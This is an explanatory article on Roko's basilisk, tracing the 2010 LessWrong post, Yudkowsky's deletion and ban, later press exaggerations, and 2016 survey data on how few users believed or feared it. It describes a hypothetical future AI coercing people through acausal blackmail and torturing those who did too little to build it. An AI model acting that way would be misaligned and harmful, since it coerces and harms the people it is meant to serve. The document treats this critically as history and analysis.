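# Did LessWrong users panic over Roko's basilisk? Press accounts, survey results and testimony

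## The 2010 post, its deletion and Yudkowsky's explanations

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a future artificial intelligence would have reason to punish people who knew it might exist but did not do all they could to help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the blog the year before, deleted the post and banned the subject. Journalists and critics later described the community as terrified.

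Roko's basilisk caused a small number of people real distress, and at least one had nightmares. There is little evidence that many LessWrong users ever accepted the argument, and about four in five of those who answered a 2016 survey said it had never made them anxious. The impression of widespread panic came mostly from Yudkowsky's own reaction in July 2010 and the ban that followed.

Anyone with a few points from other readers could publish on LessWrong. In the site's defence, Bensinger (2015) pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that a post there was therefore no sign that other users agreed with it. Roko was then an intern at Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). SIAI took donations for its work on making advanced AI safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According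 to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* (2021 copy), people at SIAI were already discussing something like his argument by July 2010. RationalWiki is a sceptical, mocking wiki hostile to LessWrong, but its editors kept much of the text that Yudkowsky deleted.

### Roko's argument

On 23 July 2010, Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It targeted coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Roko asked how such an AI would treat the people who had lived before it.

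A powerful AI that acted in humanity's interests would save lives, and more than 150,000 people die each day, so any delay in building it would mean more deaths. The AI would therefore have reason to want people in 2010 to give more money to the work than they otherwise would. It cannot go back in time and make them. But if those people can foresee that it will punish anyone who gave too little, some of them may give more, and the threat will have worked before the AI exists. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, with no contact between the two parties.

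Once the AI exists, punishing people for not donating would use up resources without changing what they had donated. An AI that followed causal decision theory, the standard account on which an agent picks the act with the best effects, would therefore not punish anyone. Roko's argument requires something like Yudkowsky's own timeless decision theory (TDT), under which an agent chooses as if its choice determined the output of every accurate copy or prediction of its reasoning.

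The prisoner's dilemma shows how a causal reasoner and a TDT agent differ. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a player faces an exact copy of themselves. The copy will make the same move, so each gets either $10 or $1. A causal reasoner still defects, because defecting pays $5 more if the copy cooperates and $1 more if it defects. A TDT agent treats the two moves as one choice, so it cooperates and gets $10. Roko applied this reasoning to a future AI and a person in 2010 who accurately predicts its behavior. If the prediction always matches what the AI does, the AI can treat its decision to punish as determining what the person predicted, and therefore how much the person gave.

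Such a threat can influence only people who know about it, so Roko wrote of punishment for "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (risks of human extinction or permanent collapse) but gave less than their entire disposable income. People who had thought about the punishment would be even more likely targets. The future might hold "fun and plenty" for those who had ignored the whole problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. Roko called this unjust, but also exactly what one should expect from a utilitarian AI, one that accepts any harm that prevents a greater harm.

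Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. When the commenter Gerard objected that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates than raise money, Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that ruled out "negative incentives" for people working to reduce existential risk. Bensinger is right that later writers got the argument backwards when they presented it as an appeal for donations.

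The post did contain a scheme for giving money, which may have added to the confusion. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko proposed that a donor who bought a ticket, firmly committed to giving any winnings to AI research, would have kept their side of the bargain with the future AI. Asked whether he was really doing this, he replied "sure". The scheme offered existing donors a way to escape the threat for the price of a ticket, so it was poorly suited to raising funds.

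### What people wrote in July 2010

The earliest report of distress comes from Roko himself. He wrote that one person at SIAI, who wished to remain anonymous, had worried severely about the possibility of punishment, "to the point of having terrible nightmares", though one might think nobody could take it seriously enough to act on it. This second-hand report describes one person's reaction to the idea inside SIAI before the post went up, so it cannot show how LessWrong's readers reacted to the post.

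Most of the commenters whose views survive argued with Roko. They objected that an AI would have no reason to carry out its threat once it existed. One put the chance of the particular AI Roko imagined at less than one in a billion. Roko asked why it should be so small, and added that with 10<sup>50</sup> future lives at stake even such a chance could matter. Yudkowsky pointed out in the same discussion that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposing AI. RationalWiki also describes commenters who complained that merely reading the post had made their own punishment more likely, but it gives no number or quotation. Another user, jimrandomh, compared the idea to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image that destroys the minds of those who see it. The name "Roko's basilisk" did not appear until early 2011.

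Singler's journal article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates Yudkowsky's reply to 24 July. The reply opened by quoting the sentence about nightmares, which at least one later reader took for Yudkowsky's own. Yudkowsky then wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot" and, in capital letters, told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking gave them a motive to follow through. He said there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people take part in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". He conceded that nobody could yet prove this formally, because TDT was not well enough worked out.

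Yudkowsky gave two reasons for banning the post. It might give people "horrible nightmares", and it might give "distant superintelligences" a motive to carry out blackmail against anyone who had thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough detail, and was not sure that he did. He told readers puzzled by his use of capital letters that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do extremely evil things, and that this called for extreme caution.

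Within four hours Yudkowsky had deleted the post and the whole discussion. He wrote in a notice that the original version had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify the deletion even if everything under discussion turned out to be false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing the topic and said he would ban further comments on it.

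Yudkowsky wrote of "some readers", whereas Roko had mentioned only one person. Yudkowsky did not say how many readers he meant or describe the damage, and he may have included the SIAI colleague. His notice is good evidence that he believed some people had been harmed, but it gives little indication of how many.

### Five years of the ban

Yudkowsky banned discussion of the subject but did not ban Roko. Roko deleted his own posts and comments and left the site. He came back briefly some months later and said he wished he had never come across the ideas behind the argument.

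In December 2010 a user called waitingforgodel published *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* to protest against Yudkowsky's removal of another post. Seven weeks earlier the user had vowed to answer each act of censorship by raising existential risk by 0.0001 per cent, and now reported having done so. According to RationalWiki, the user did this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of making some harmful regulation slightly more likely. The user denied that this was blackmail. Yudkowsky did not give way, consistent with his advice about threats.

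Moderators kept removing basilisk discussions, sometimes whole comment threads at a time. RationalWiki notes that most of the removed comments were counterarguments, so seriously worried readers had fewer refutations to read. This seems to be the ban's worst practical fault, since it withheld the material most likely to calm the anxious readers it may have been meant to protect.

Enforcement of the ban loosened before the ban ended. About two and a half years after the post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and discussed the basilisk there, though he mostly declined to explain why he thought his opponents' arguments failed. When the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in November 2014, LessWrong users discussed it on LessWrong itself, in a 234-comment thread titled *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. Several were blunt about the moderation, and one complained that Yudkowsky had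 removed people from the LessWrong Facebook group after they joined threads about a critical article in Slate. Yudkowsky replied that he had removed everyone he saw making stupid comments, and that people mocking the site over the basilisk were a legitimate target, but not the only one. In October 2015 Bensinger announced that the ban was no longer in effect, though moderators might still delete poor discussions.

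### Yudkowsky's later account

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation in comments on r/Futurology, a Reddit forum, probably in August 2014, a few weeks after the Slate article of 17 July. Singler cites another of his comments from the same discussion and dates it to 4 August 2014. Some accounts, including Wikipedia's, wrongly give the year as 2015. Users in the xkcd thread of 21 November 2014 were already linking to his r/Futurology reply, and one praised him for admitting there that the deletion had been a mistake.

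Yudkowsky wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He was indignant "to the point of genuine emotional shock" that someone would find an idea he believed would make future AIs torture anyone who thought of it, then promptly post it on the public internet. He said he also erred by not stating clearly that he did not think Roko was right. It was obvious to him that no CEV-based AI would behave this way. He skipped over that point without noticing and reacted to a whole class of similar scenarios, forgetting that other readers were not specialists and would not do the same.

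On this account, Yudkowsky feared that "some unknown variant" might work where Roko's version did not. He regarded the whole class of ideas as possible information hazards, meaning information that can harm people who learn it or others. He saw no reason to leave the post up, however small the danger, because nobody stood to gain anything from reading about them. He compared posting it to painting the image from Langford's story on walls, as the story's villains do.

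Yudkowsky also explained why he thought the basilisk failed. He did not want to rely on the simplest objection, that punishment gains the AI nothing, because the theories that allow cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, including his own, also call that objection into question. He put more weight on how much the person and the AI would have to know about each other. An AI that wants to influence people would do best if they believed its threat and it never had to spend anything on carrying it out. To rule out such a bluff, a person would need very detailed knowledge of the AI, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, had enough. He was reluctant to write even this, because describing an obstacle might help someone get round it. The same concern probably explains why he said so little in the earlier Reddit thread.

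In another Reddit comment, he put the probability at "~0" that a Friendly AI (his term for a superintelligence that reliably serves human values) would torture people who had not helped to create it, and denied ever having said otherwise. He also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

Yudkowsky has kept to the general policy on threats that he announced in 2010. In a later comment, he discussed "commitment races", in which agents rush to bind themselves before their rivals do. He imagined someone demanding $6 when he thought $5 was fair, and threatening to leave them both with nothing if he refused. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand would bring in slightly less than $5 on average and the other party would gain nothing by making it. This reasoning is close to the "equilibrium" in his first reply, though the comment was not about the basilisk.

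### The later account and the 2010 words

One user who commented on Bensinger's post did not believe Yudkowsky's explanation. After going through the 2010 reply line by line, the user concluded that Yudkowsky had thought the argument plausible enough for somebody to develop into a correct one, and had been "genuinely scared by it". The user also argued that Yudkowsky's known views committed him to Roko's conclusion, because the threat seems to follow if a future AI is powerful enough to punish even the dead, has utilitarian values and follows an acausal decision theory, and Yudkowsky appeared to accept all three conditions. Bensinger answered that an agent able to bind itself to carrying out threats should be equally able to bind itself to ignoring them, and that SIAI had never endorsed torturing everyone who fell short of perfect generosity. The user's inference from Yudkowsky's views is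 weak in any case, since it moves from what he ought to have believed to what he did believe, and his own words are better evidence of that.

Those words support much of the later account. Both the reply and the deletion notice explicitly state the wish to spare people nightmares, which Bensinger lists among Yudkowsky's reasons. Yudkowsky's fury at Roko is obvious. He also doubted that any human knew enough to become a victim, and he repeated that doubt in July 2014 on the blog Marginal Revolution, shortly before the r/Futurology comments. The reply even gives indirect support to his claim that he never took the CEV part seriously. It mentions CEV only in the line he quoted from Roko. The blackmailers it describes are "distant superintelligences", and he expected a Friendly AI to cancel out their threats.

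But Yudkowsky did not write anywhere in the reply that Roko was wrong. In the notice he wrote that the issues under discussion were "hopefully" false, a weak word given that he later said their falsity was obvious from the start. The word may have covered the variants he said he had in mind, but no reader in 2010 could have known that.

Yudkowsky's explanation of his anger also changed a little. In 2010 he presented the danger as his own view, writing that it takes cleverness to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought" and lamenting that people could do that and then fail to keep quiet about it. In 2014 he stressed that Roko had endangered people according to Roko's own beliefs. He also wrote in 2014 that, so far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten" by the basilisk. This fits his earlier statements if he meant that no AI had a motive to punish anyone, but his own deletion notice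 contradicts it if he meant that nobody had come to any harm.

Critics and defenders each rely on half of Yudkowsky's reply about blackmail. He did tell readers to ignore such threats, as his defenders say, but he did so because he thought that dwelling on them might make them real. He listed this danger alongside the nightmares as a reason for the ban. He did not use the word "variant" in 2010, but he expressed the same worry. Most likely, he disbelieved Roko's version but thought that something near it might be dangerous, and by 2014 he preferred to talk about Roko's irresponsibility.

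Others can only guess how much danger Yudkowsky saw in the basilisk. One of the doubters under Bensinger's post supposed that he gave some version of it about a 10 per cent chance of working. Bensinger said he would be very surprised if Yudkowsky had given even a 5 per cent chance that a realistic quick fix could make the argument work on humans, and he thought the ban owed more to anger than to fear. The doubter replied that anger might explain an outburst at Roko, but hardly a ban that lasted for years. That seems right, since Yudkowsky called his own conduct foolish in 2014 and the ban formally stayed in place until October 2015.

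## How RationalWiki and the press described the reaction

While LessWrong's ban lasted, RationalWiki was the main place where an outsider could read about the basilisk. Its editors first mentioned it in their article on LessWrong. In a later article, *Roko's basilisk*, they recalled that RationalWiki had been "about the only place on the Internet talking about it at all", and that distressed LessWrong readers had begun emailing them for help. Singler's academic paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites RationalWiki's copy of Roko's deleted post.

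LessWrong users could not easily correct the record, because the ban also covered corrections. One of them complained in 2022 that RationalWiki used to rank so high on Google that every journalist who looked up LessWrong found the basilisk there. LessWrong's wiki had no official page on the subject until October 2015. Its editors concede on that page, also titled *Roko's basilisk*, that the ban "had the opposite of its intended effect", because forbidding the topic drew attention to it. They also blame sites like RationalWiki for spreading the assumption that Yudkowsky banned the argument because LessWrong users accepted it.

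### What RationalWiki's editors wrote

The March 2021 text of RationalWiki's article makes a slightly different claim, that the argument "is taken quite seriously by some people, primarily some denizens of LessWrong". Its footnote gives one example from the site and mentions private emails. The article cites the same footnote for its statement that some people had suffered "serious psychological distress" even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. It also says that some LessWrong posters were trying to work out how to erase evidence of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct and torture them, and supports this with a single link, described only by the word "Really."

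The editors do name Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of MIRI. In December 2013 he told fellow neoreactionaries, members of a far-right internet movement, that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". He is an example of what the editors described, although taking an idea seriously is not the same as believing it.

This evidence is good enough if "some people" means a handful. It does not support the editors' further claim that commenters under Roko's post found the reasoning "so compelling" that they expected extra punishment for having read it.

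The editors also conceded that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true, but wrote that both "advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". They meant Yudkowsky's views on superintelligence, utilitarian arithmetic, decision theory and personal identity. Yudkowsky holds that an accurate copy of a person's mind is that same person. Anyone who agrees has reason to fear the torture of a future simulation of themselves, rather than regard it as a stranger's misfortune. The editors observed that many of the people upset by the basilisk seemed to share this view.

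This helps to explain why the idea could frighten LessWrong readers in particular. It does not show that many of them reached the conclusion, because the argument needs every one of its premises. The same editors later list a dozen assumptions behind the basilisk and point out that each extra condition makes the whole less likely. Ten independent conditions with even odds would all hold less than once in a thousand times. One of the assumptions is that a human can usefully model a superintelligence, which the editors note Yudkowsky rejects.

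Much of the article is meant to calm people down. The editors told worried readers that others had "worked through it and calmed down okay", that decision theories do not bind human beings, and that a therapist would know how to treat an anxiety that the sufferer knows is unreasonable. RationalWiki publicised the fear, but it also published the refutations that LessWrong's moderators were deleting.

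### Early press coverage and Slate

Journalists had found the story by 25 July 2012, when Nitasha Tiku published "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", a feature on New York's futurists, on the website BetaBeat. The New York Observer also put the feature on its cover. RationalWiki cites it as a sign that LessWrong's rationalists were "still shying away from speaking of it out loud" two years after the post, and adds that LessWrong's moderators deleted part of a discussion of the news coverage.

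Users' reluctance to discuss the basilisk is weak evidence of fear, because a reporter in 2012 would have had difficulty telling whether they were frightened or just obeying the ban. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, blamed the secrecy, writing that the topic "was hurriedly hidden away. And thus a legend was born." Moderators also removed his comment.

Google searches for "Roko's basilisk" began to rise in late 2012, and the science fiction writer Charles Stross wrote about it on his blog in February 2013. But later writers relied most on David Auerbach's article for Slate, published on 17 July 2014. Slate headlined it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and asked in the subtitle why techno-futurists were "so freaked out" by the basilisk, taking for granted that they were.

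Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. He also suggested that believing in the basilisk "may simply be a 'referendum on autism'". Bensinger took this to mean that a significant number of LessWrong users accepted Roko's reasoning, and did so because they were autistic. Read literally, the sentence is only about whoever believes in the basilisk and leaves open whether that is five people or five hundred. Bensinger's complaint was that Auerbach never addressed how many users believed it, "if any". This seems fair, given the subtitle. (The 2016 survey later made it possible to test the remark about autism.)

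Auerbach wrote that he worried less about the basilisk "than about people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality", and he compared the LessWrong view of the coming superintelligence to belief in a god. This broader criticism could be right even if Roko's post had frightened nobody. But readers who remembered only the headline and the breakdowns would have taken the article to be about mass fright.

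### From one person's nightmares to several near breakdown

The claim about breakdowns seems to have grown out of two statements from July 2010. Roko reported that one person at SIAI was severely worried and had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky, in a deletion notice written within hours, referred to "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", but he didn't say how many or mention nightmares. Neither man mentioned a breakdown, but Auerbach wrote that several users had nightmares and described the damage as near breakdown. Most likely he, or someone he relied on, combined the nightmares in Roko's statement with the plural "readers" in Yudkowsky's notice.

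Other changes were smaller. Roko wrote of "one person", which RationalWiki's editors changed to "at least one", though they otherwise report his sentence correctly. The entertainment site Grunge later ran its own article titled *Roko's basilisk*, subtitled "The Thought Experiment That Could Enslave The Human Race". According to the article, which credits Slate, the post caused "such uproar and stress in users" that Yudkowsky deleted the thread.

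The Grunge version has some basis, since Yudkowsky did say that harm to readers was sufficient reason for the deletion. But it changes "at least some readers" to users in general, and it leaves out his anger at Roko. Most of the uproar was a reaction to the deletion. Grunge then quotes Roko's wish never to have found "the tools to inflict such large amounts of potential self-harm". Roko wrote this in December 2010, more than four months after the post, in a thread about research careers. He regretted his whole encounter with transhumanism and the singularity, and the basilisk was only part of that.

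Not every retelling exaggerated. *Redux*, on the science writers' blog The Last Word on Nothing, quotes Yudkowsky's notice, including the words "at least some readers", and treats the terror mostly as a joke at the reader's expense. Another blogger's *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, by contrast, still quotes Auerbach's sentence about what Yudkowsky said. It acknowledges that some people worried about AI "will say they don't believe in any version" of the basilisk, but says the story still reveals the powers that rationalists ascribe to superintelligence.

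In March 2025 James Felton of IFLScience introduced a different error in *Roko's basilisk*, where he printed Roko's sentence about the colleague with nightmares as the opening of Yudkowsky's reply, directly before "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". Yudkowsky had quoted the sentence to answer it, and the mistake is easy to make if a copy of the reply loses the formatting that marks a quotation.

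Felton mentioned only one frightened person, so he did not enlarge the supposed panic, but he changed the source of the report. In his version, LessWrong founder Yudkowsky personally vouches for a severely frightened colleague and then bans the subject, which makes the ban look like a direct response to a case Yudkowsky knew about. The report actually came from Roko, and Yudkowsky neither confirmed nor disputed it in his reply.

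### Did anyone use the basilisk to raise money?

The press also repeated a claim about donations. When Bensinger wrote in October 2015, RationalWiki's editors compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and called it "an argument used to try and suggest" that others should accept certain beliefs about the singularity, or even pay to support them. Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should devote themselves to God however unlikely God's existence is, because the sacrifice is finite and the possible reward or punishment is infinite.

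Business Insider drew a similar lesson in August 2014, telling readers that they had "better help the robots make the world a better place" or the robots would kill them. Like Business Insider, the website Outer Places got Roko's conclusion backwards, reporting that he claimed everyone should work to appease an omnipotent AI.

Bensinger explained the mistake as one of logic. Roko had claimed that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who gave too little. Someone who accepts that claim might decide to give more, or might decide, as Roko did, to make sure that nobody builds the AI. Reporting the claim as an appeal for money adds a conclusion that Roko rejected.

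His more serious charge was that the claim lacked evidence. RationalWiki's editors had written, in the passive voice, of an argument "used" to win converts and donations, but neither they nor anyone who repeated the claim ever named a person who had used it that way. Bensinger suspected that other sites had simply copied it. He also pointed out that accusing somebody of extorting money with a bad argument is much worse than saying they own a blog where a bad argument once appeared.

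By March 2021 RationalWiki had softened its wording. It said the basilisk "resembles" Pascal's wager in suggesting that people should weigh punishment against reward and perhaps give financial support, but it no longer said that anyone had used it for this purpose. It correctly reported that Roko was pointing out a possible flaw in CEV, and noted that in 2020 he had dismissed the basilisk by comparing it to Pascal's wager himself. He thought the usual objection to the wager, that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands, also defeated the basilisk.

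The editors did have a reason to connect the basilisk with fund-raising. SIAI told supporters that its work was supremely important, and the editors cite a talk in which the speaker estimated that donations saved about eight lives per dollar. Luke Muehlhauser objected that critics had taken the figure out of context. Anna Salamon wrote in January 2014 that her estimate of what donations achieved had fallen but was still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust. It is reasonable to doubt such numbers, but they are claims about the good that donations do, not threats against people who don't donate.

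So Bensinger's charge still applies to the 2021 text. Its clearest example of someone who helps to build an AI out of fear of the basilisk is a fictional character, the programmer Gilfoyle in a 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*.

Bensinger wrote that LessWrong users did not generally accept Roko's arguments and that commenters promptly rejected them, but he gave no count of believers either. He put much of the blame for the "mythology" on LessWrong's moderation, which had left users little chance to explain what they thought.

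Yudkowsky had been less tactful about RationalWiki. In the November 2014 thread about the xkcd comic, he posted a twelve-paragraph comment about RationalWiki, which nobody had brought up. Another user, Alexander Wales, told him that this was "not an optimal damage control strategy".

### David Gerard's part

David Gerard was one of RationalWiki's most active editors. He also ran its servers and had been a volunteer administrator on Wikipedia since 2004. He began posting on LessWrong in October 2010, three months after Roko's post, so he is probably not the commenter called Gerard who had warned Roko about pitchforks. He came to know the community well, writing more than three thousand comments there, most of them civil, before he stopped in 2014.

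In 2024 a blogger published a long investigation of Gerard's editing. According to the blogger, Gerard returned to RationalWiki's basilisk article hundreds of times from early 2013. Soon after the affair, Gerard had called it "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that it would feature in every history of the site. The blogger thinks he set out to make this come true. The blogger also accuses him of giving interviews to journalists on subjects he cared about, then making sure that the right quotations reached Wikipedia, where he had great influence over which publications editors treated as reliable.

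The blogger admitted to not being impartial, having held strong opinions about Gerard for years. Gerard declined to comment, saying he could not see it as a productive use of his time. The edits are public, so anyone can count them. Gerard's motive is much harder to establish, and the blogger's account that he was taking revenge on a community he once liked is an interpretation. Gerard's hundreds of edits show that he cared about the article, not that what he wrote was false.

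There is a reasonable case for what RationalWiki did, because LessWrong had left a gap, frightened people were asking for help, and someone had to preserve the counterarguments. For Wikipedia, Gerard's rule was that if no reliable source had covered something, "then the real world didn't care". Slate and Business Insider had covered the basilisk, so by this rule it belonged on Wikipedia.

The rule's weakness is that an article in a well-known publication can still contain inaccurate sentences. Gerard had once made this point himself in a LessWrong comment, where he mocked Wikipedia for regarding newspapers as reliable and said that anyone a newspaper had ever quoted would "laugh hysterically in horror" at the idea. Bensinger used the term "citogenesis" for the process in which a wiki's editors write something without good evidence, a journalist repeats it, and the journalist's article then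 becomes the evidence. The donation claim fits this pattern fairly well, but the breakdown claim does not, at least based on the 2021 text, because RationalWiki's editors did not make it there. It appears to have come from Slate.

### Recent accounts

Wikipedia's current article on the basilisk is much more restrained than Slate's. It attributes the report of nightmares to Roko, mentions only one sufferer, and includes Bensinger's point that Roko was arguing against building the AI. It also quotes the LessWrong user Gwern, who thought that only a few people there took the basilisk very seriously. The introduction says that reports of panicked users "were later dismissed as exaggerations or inconsequential", but doesn't say who dismissed them. Two of the three sources it gives are LessWrong's own wiki and Yudkowsky's comments on Reddit, which are hardly independent.

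News coverage is still mixed. Felton's article for IFLScience calls the ban brief, although it lasted more than five years, and warns readers that they might regret reading on. But he says only that the post caused "quite a stir" and that the idea "clearly scared some people". He thinks worrying about it is a little silly.

Other reporters have written about the basilisk because of the Zizians, a small group on the fringe of the rationalist community that US authorities have linked to several deaths. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, after whom the group is named, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted LaSota's blog, in which LaSota describes coming to believe that "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture LaSota for persisting in trying to save the world. LaSota took this threat seriously, but it nearly reverses Roko's argument, in which a benevolent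 AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world.

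## What the 2016 LessWrong survey found

None of these writers, friendly or hostile, had any figures. LessWrong users had filled in a survey nearly every year since 2009, but it had never included a question about the basilisk. In 2012 some users wanted one on whether people approved of how Yudkowsky had handled the affair. Scott Alexander, the blogger who ran the survey, replied, "Kind of want to avoid beating a dead basilisk."

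One user warned him, "If you don't beat it, someone else will," citing RationalWiki and a newspaper. The user expected most people to disapprove of the ban, and wanted a result that LessWrong's defenders could link to in rebuttals. Another user thought the answers would be worthless, because people would be tempted to condemn the ban just to show that they were not in a cult. Respondents in 2016 had a similar motive to play down any belief in the basilisk, since outsiders had been mocking the site over it for years.

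The proposed question would not have measured fear, since a person could dislike the ban and still worry about the basilisk. Until 2016, people could only guess how many users were worried. In a discussion of the Slate article, one user estimated that perhaps fewer than ten people believed in the basilisk, and thought that rather more avoided the subject just in case, because of Yudkowsky's reaction.

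### Who answered

The 2016 survey ran from 24 March to 1 May and drew 3,083 respondents, about twice as many as in 2014. By then many users had moved from LessWrong to other blogs and social media, and the organisers wanted to reach this "diaspora" too. The user Elo, who announced the survey in *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), asked readers to share it with friends in "associated circles". One commenter objected that answers from people who had never used LessWrong would be noise. Others replied that these people would make a useful comparison group.

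Only 13.4 per cent of those who answered a question about their reading were regular readers of LessWrong, while 63.7 per cent regularly read Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. But fewer than 5 per cent had never read LessWrong. Reaching beyond regular readers was partly an advantage, because the survey could still count people who had left the site, perhaps over the basilisk.

However, the survey's respondents were a poor sample of the people who read LessWrong in July 2010. The median respondent was 26, so about 20 when Roko published his post, and many had probably not yet found the site. Anyone upset enough to leave the community entirely would also have been unlikely to see the survey.

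JD, who ran the survey and analysed the answers, included a section on the basilisk because one or two questions would have left the results open to "rampant speculation". About a third of respondents did not answer the section's first question. Of the 2,077 who did, 73.2 per cent knew what the basilisk was, 7.6 per cent had only heard of it and 19.2 per cent had not heard of it.

About 1,600 people said where they had read the argument:

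| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Roko's post on LessWrong | 20.2% |
| RationalWiki | 19.6% |
| LessWrong's wiki | 14.6% |
| Word of mouth | 13.9% |
| Other | 12.1% |
| Reddit | 10.7% |
| A news article | 4.4% |
| xkcd | 3.8% |

Roko's post was online only briefly, so the 323 people who named it cannot all have seen the original unless the survey reached a remarkable share of its first readers. Some probably read a copy. Most of the others learned of the argument second-hand, often from a page that also mocked or refuted it, so they may have reacted more mildly than people who came across the post without warning. Few respondents learned of the argument from the press, though Slate's coverage may still have affected LessWrong's reputation.

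### How many thought the argument was correct

Of the 1,469 people who said whether Roko's argument was correct, 1,055 (71.8 per cent) answered no and 75 (5.1 per cent) answered yes. The other 339 (23.1 per cent) answered that it was correct but that its logical conclusions do not apply "for other reasons".

It would be misleading to add the two kinds of yes together and report that 28 per cent of respondents accepted the argument, because the third answer rejects the conclusion that anyone should expect punishment. JD thought this answer meant about the same as no, and noted that people who chose it were about as likely to donate to MIRI as those who said no. Similar donations are weak evidence of similar beliefs. Still, the answer's wording favours JD's reading, although some of these respondents may have found Roko's reasoning hard to fault.

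Even 5 per cent surprised JD, who had expected a couple of per cent at most. Eight of the 75 endorsed the argument despite having said earlier that they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. JD also suspected that the result reflected the "lizardman constant", the few per cent of people in any survey who will agree to almost any absurd statement. JD regretted not having measured this with a control question asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus.

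Other questions can serve as a partial substitute. Elsewhere in the survey, JD listed an invented story, "Synthesis", to catch people who claimed to have read everything. Only six of about 1,700 respondents said they had read all of it. In the unfiltered data seven did, and one of them called Roko's argument correct.

Later surveys also turned up few absurd answers. *2022 Survey Results* reports an average probability of 0.3 per cent that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, with no answer above 7 per cent. A 2023 census asked how likely it was that Obama was a hippopotamus. Of 513 people, two were practically certain that he was, and one put the chance at 69.42 per cent. These surveys had much smaller samples, and giving a probability is different from ticking yes, but the results suggest that jokes and carelessness account for fewer of the 75 than JD supposed.

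A better reason to doubt the figure is that many of the 75 did not answer as believers would. Anyone who thought that knowing about a future AI exposed people to punishment should have considered such ideas dangerous. Yet only about 36 of the 75 said that "Basilisk-like thought experiments" were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, with or without social reasons as well. They made up 2.5 per cent of those who answered the question about correctness. Some of the rest may have misread the question or had in mind a version in which the AI also rewards people. For the share of believers in this sample, a range of 2 to 5 per cent seems reasonable.

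The true number could be higher if some believers hid their belief. Only eight people skipped the question about whether they knew of the basilisk but answered the one on depression right after that section, so few can have avoided the subject by leaving it blank. Believers could also have lied about their belief or claimed never to have heard of the basilisk. JD doubted that many had, because if one LessWrong user in twenty believed the argument, some of JD's acquaintances should have too. This is weak evidence, since JD also expected these acquaintances to be offended by the question. JD saw no sign that outsiders had flooded the survey with false answers, but had not investigated thoroughly enough to rule it out.

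None of these figures is close to a majority, which supports Bensinger's statement in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that LessWrong users did not generally accept Roko's reasoning. The survey also suggests that the guess of fewer than ten believers was too low, at least for the wider community of 2016.

### Whether they thought such ideas dangerous

About 1,500 people answered the question about danger, and 53.4 per cent of them saw none. The most common reason for answering yes, chosen by 16.7 per cent, was that such thought experiments make everybody involved look foolish. Another 12.8 per cent saw only other social dangers, such as a cult using the thought experiments. A further 4.2 per cent worried only about decision theory, and 9 per cent chose both decision theory and social reasons. The remaining 3.6 per cent had some other reason.

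JD pointed out that the 4.2 per cent was close to the 5.1 per cent who called Roko's argument correct, but this comparison leaves out the people who chose both reasons. With them included, about 13 per cent saw a danger in the decision theory itself, more than twice the share who thought Roko was right. Most of that 13 per cent must therefore have rejected or doubted his version but thought something like it could do harm. Yudkowsky later described his own view similarly.

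Other respondents were mainly embarrassed. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* includes written answers about the community's problems. One respondent called the basilisk "silly and mildly off-putting", a "Rational Devil" to go with the AI's "Rational Messiah". Another complained that people had focused so much on how ridiculous the basilisk was that they never considered more plausible ideas about acausal trade.

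### How many worried, and for how long

Of the 1,606 people who answered, 1,275 (79.4 per cent) had never felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Another 142 (8.8 per cent) had, and 189 (11.8 per cent) had "but only because I worry about everything". JD pointed out that even a second's unease would count as anxiety.

The survey then asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about it, and 1,518 answered.

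| Longest time spent worrying | People |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| A few seconds | 237 |
| A minute | 298 |
| An hour | 176 |
| A day | 40 |
| Two days | 16 |
| Three days | 12 |
| A week | 12 |
| A month | 5 |
| One to three months | 2 |
| Nine months to a year | 1 |
| Over a year | 1 |
| Years | 4 |

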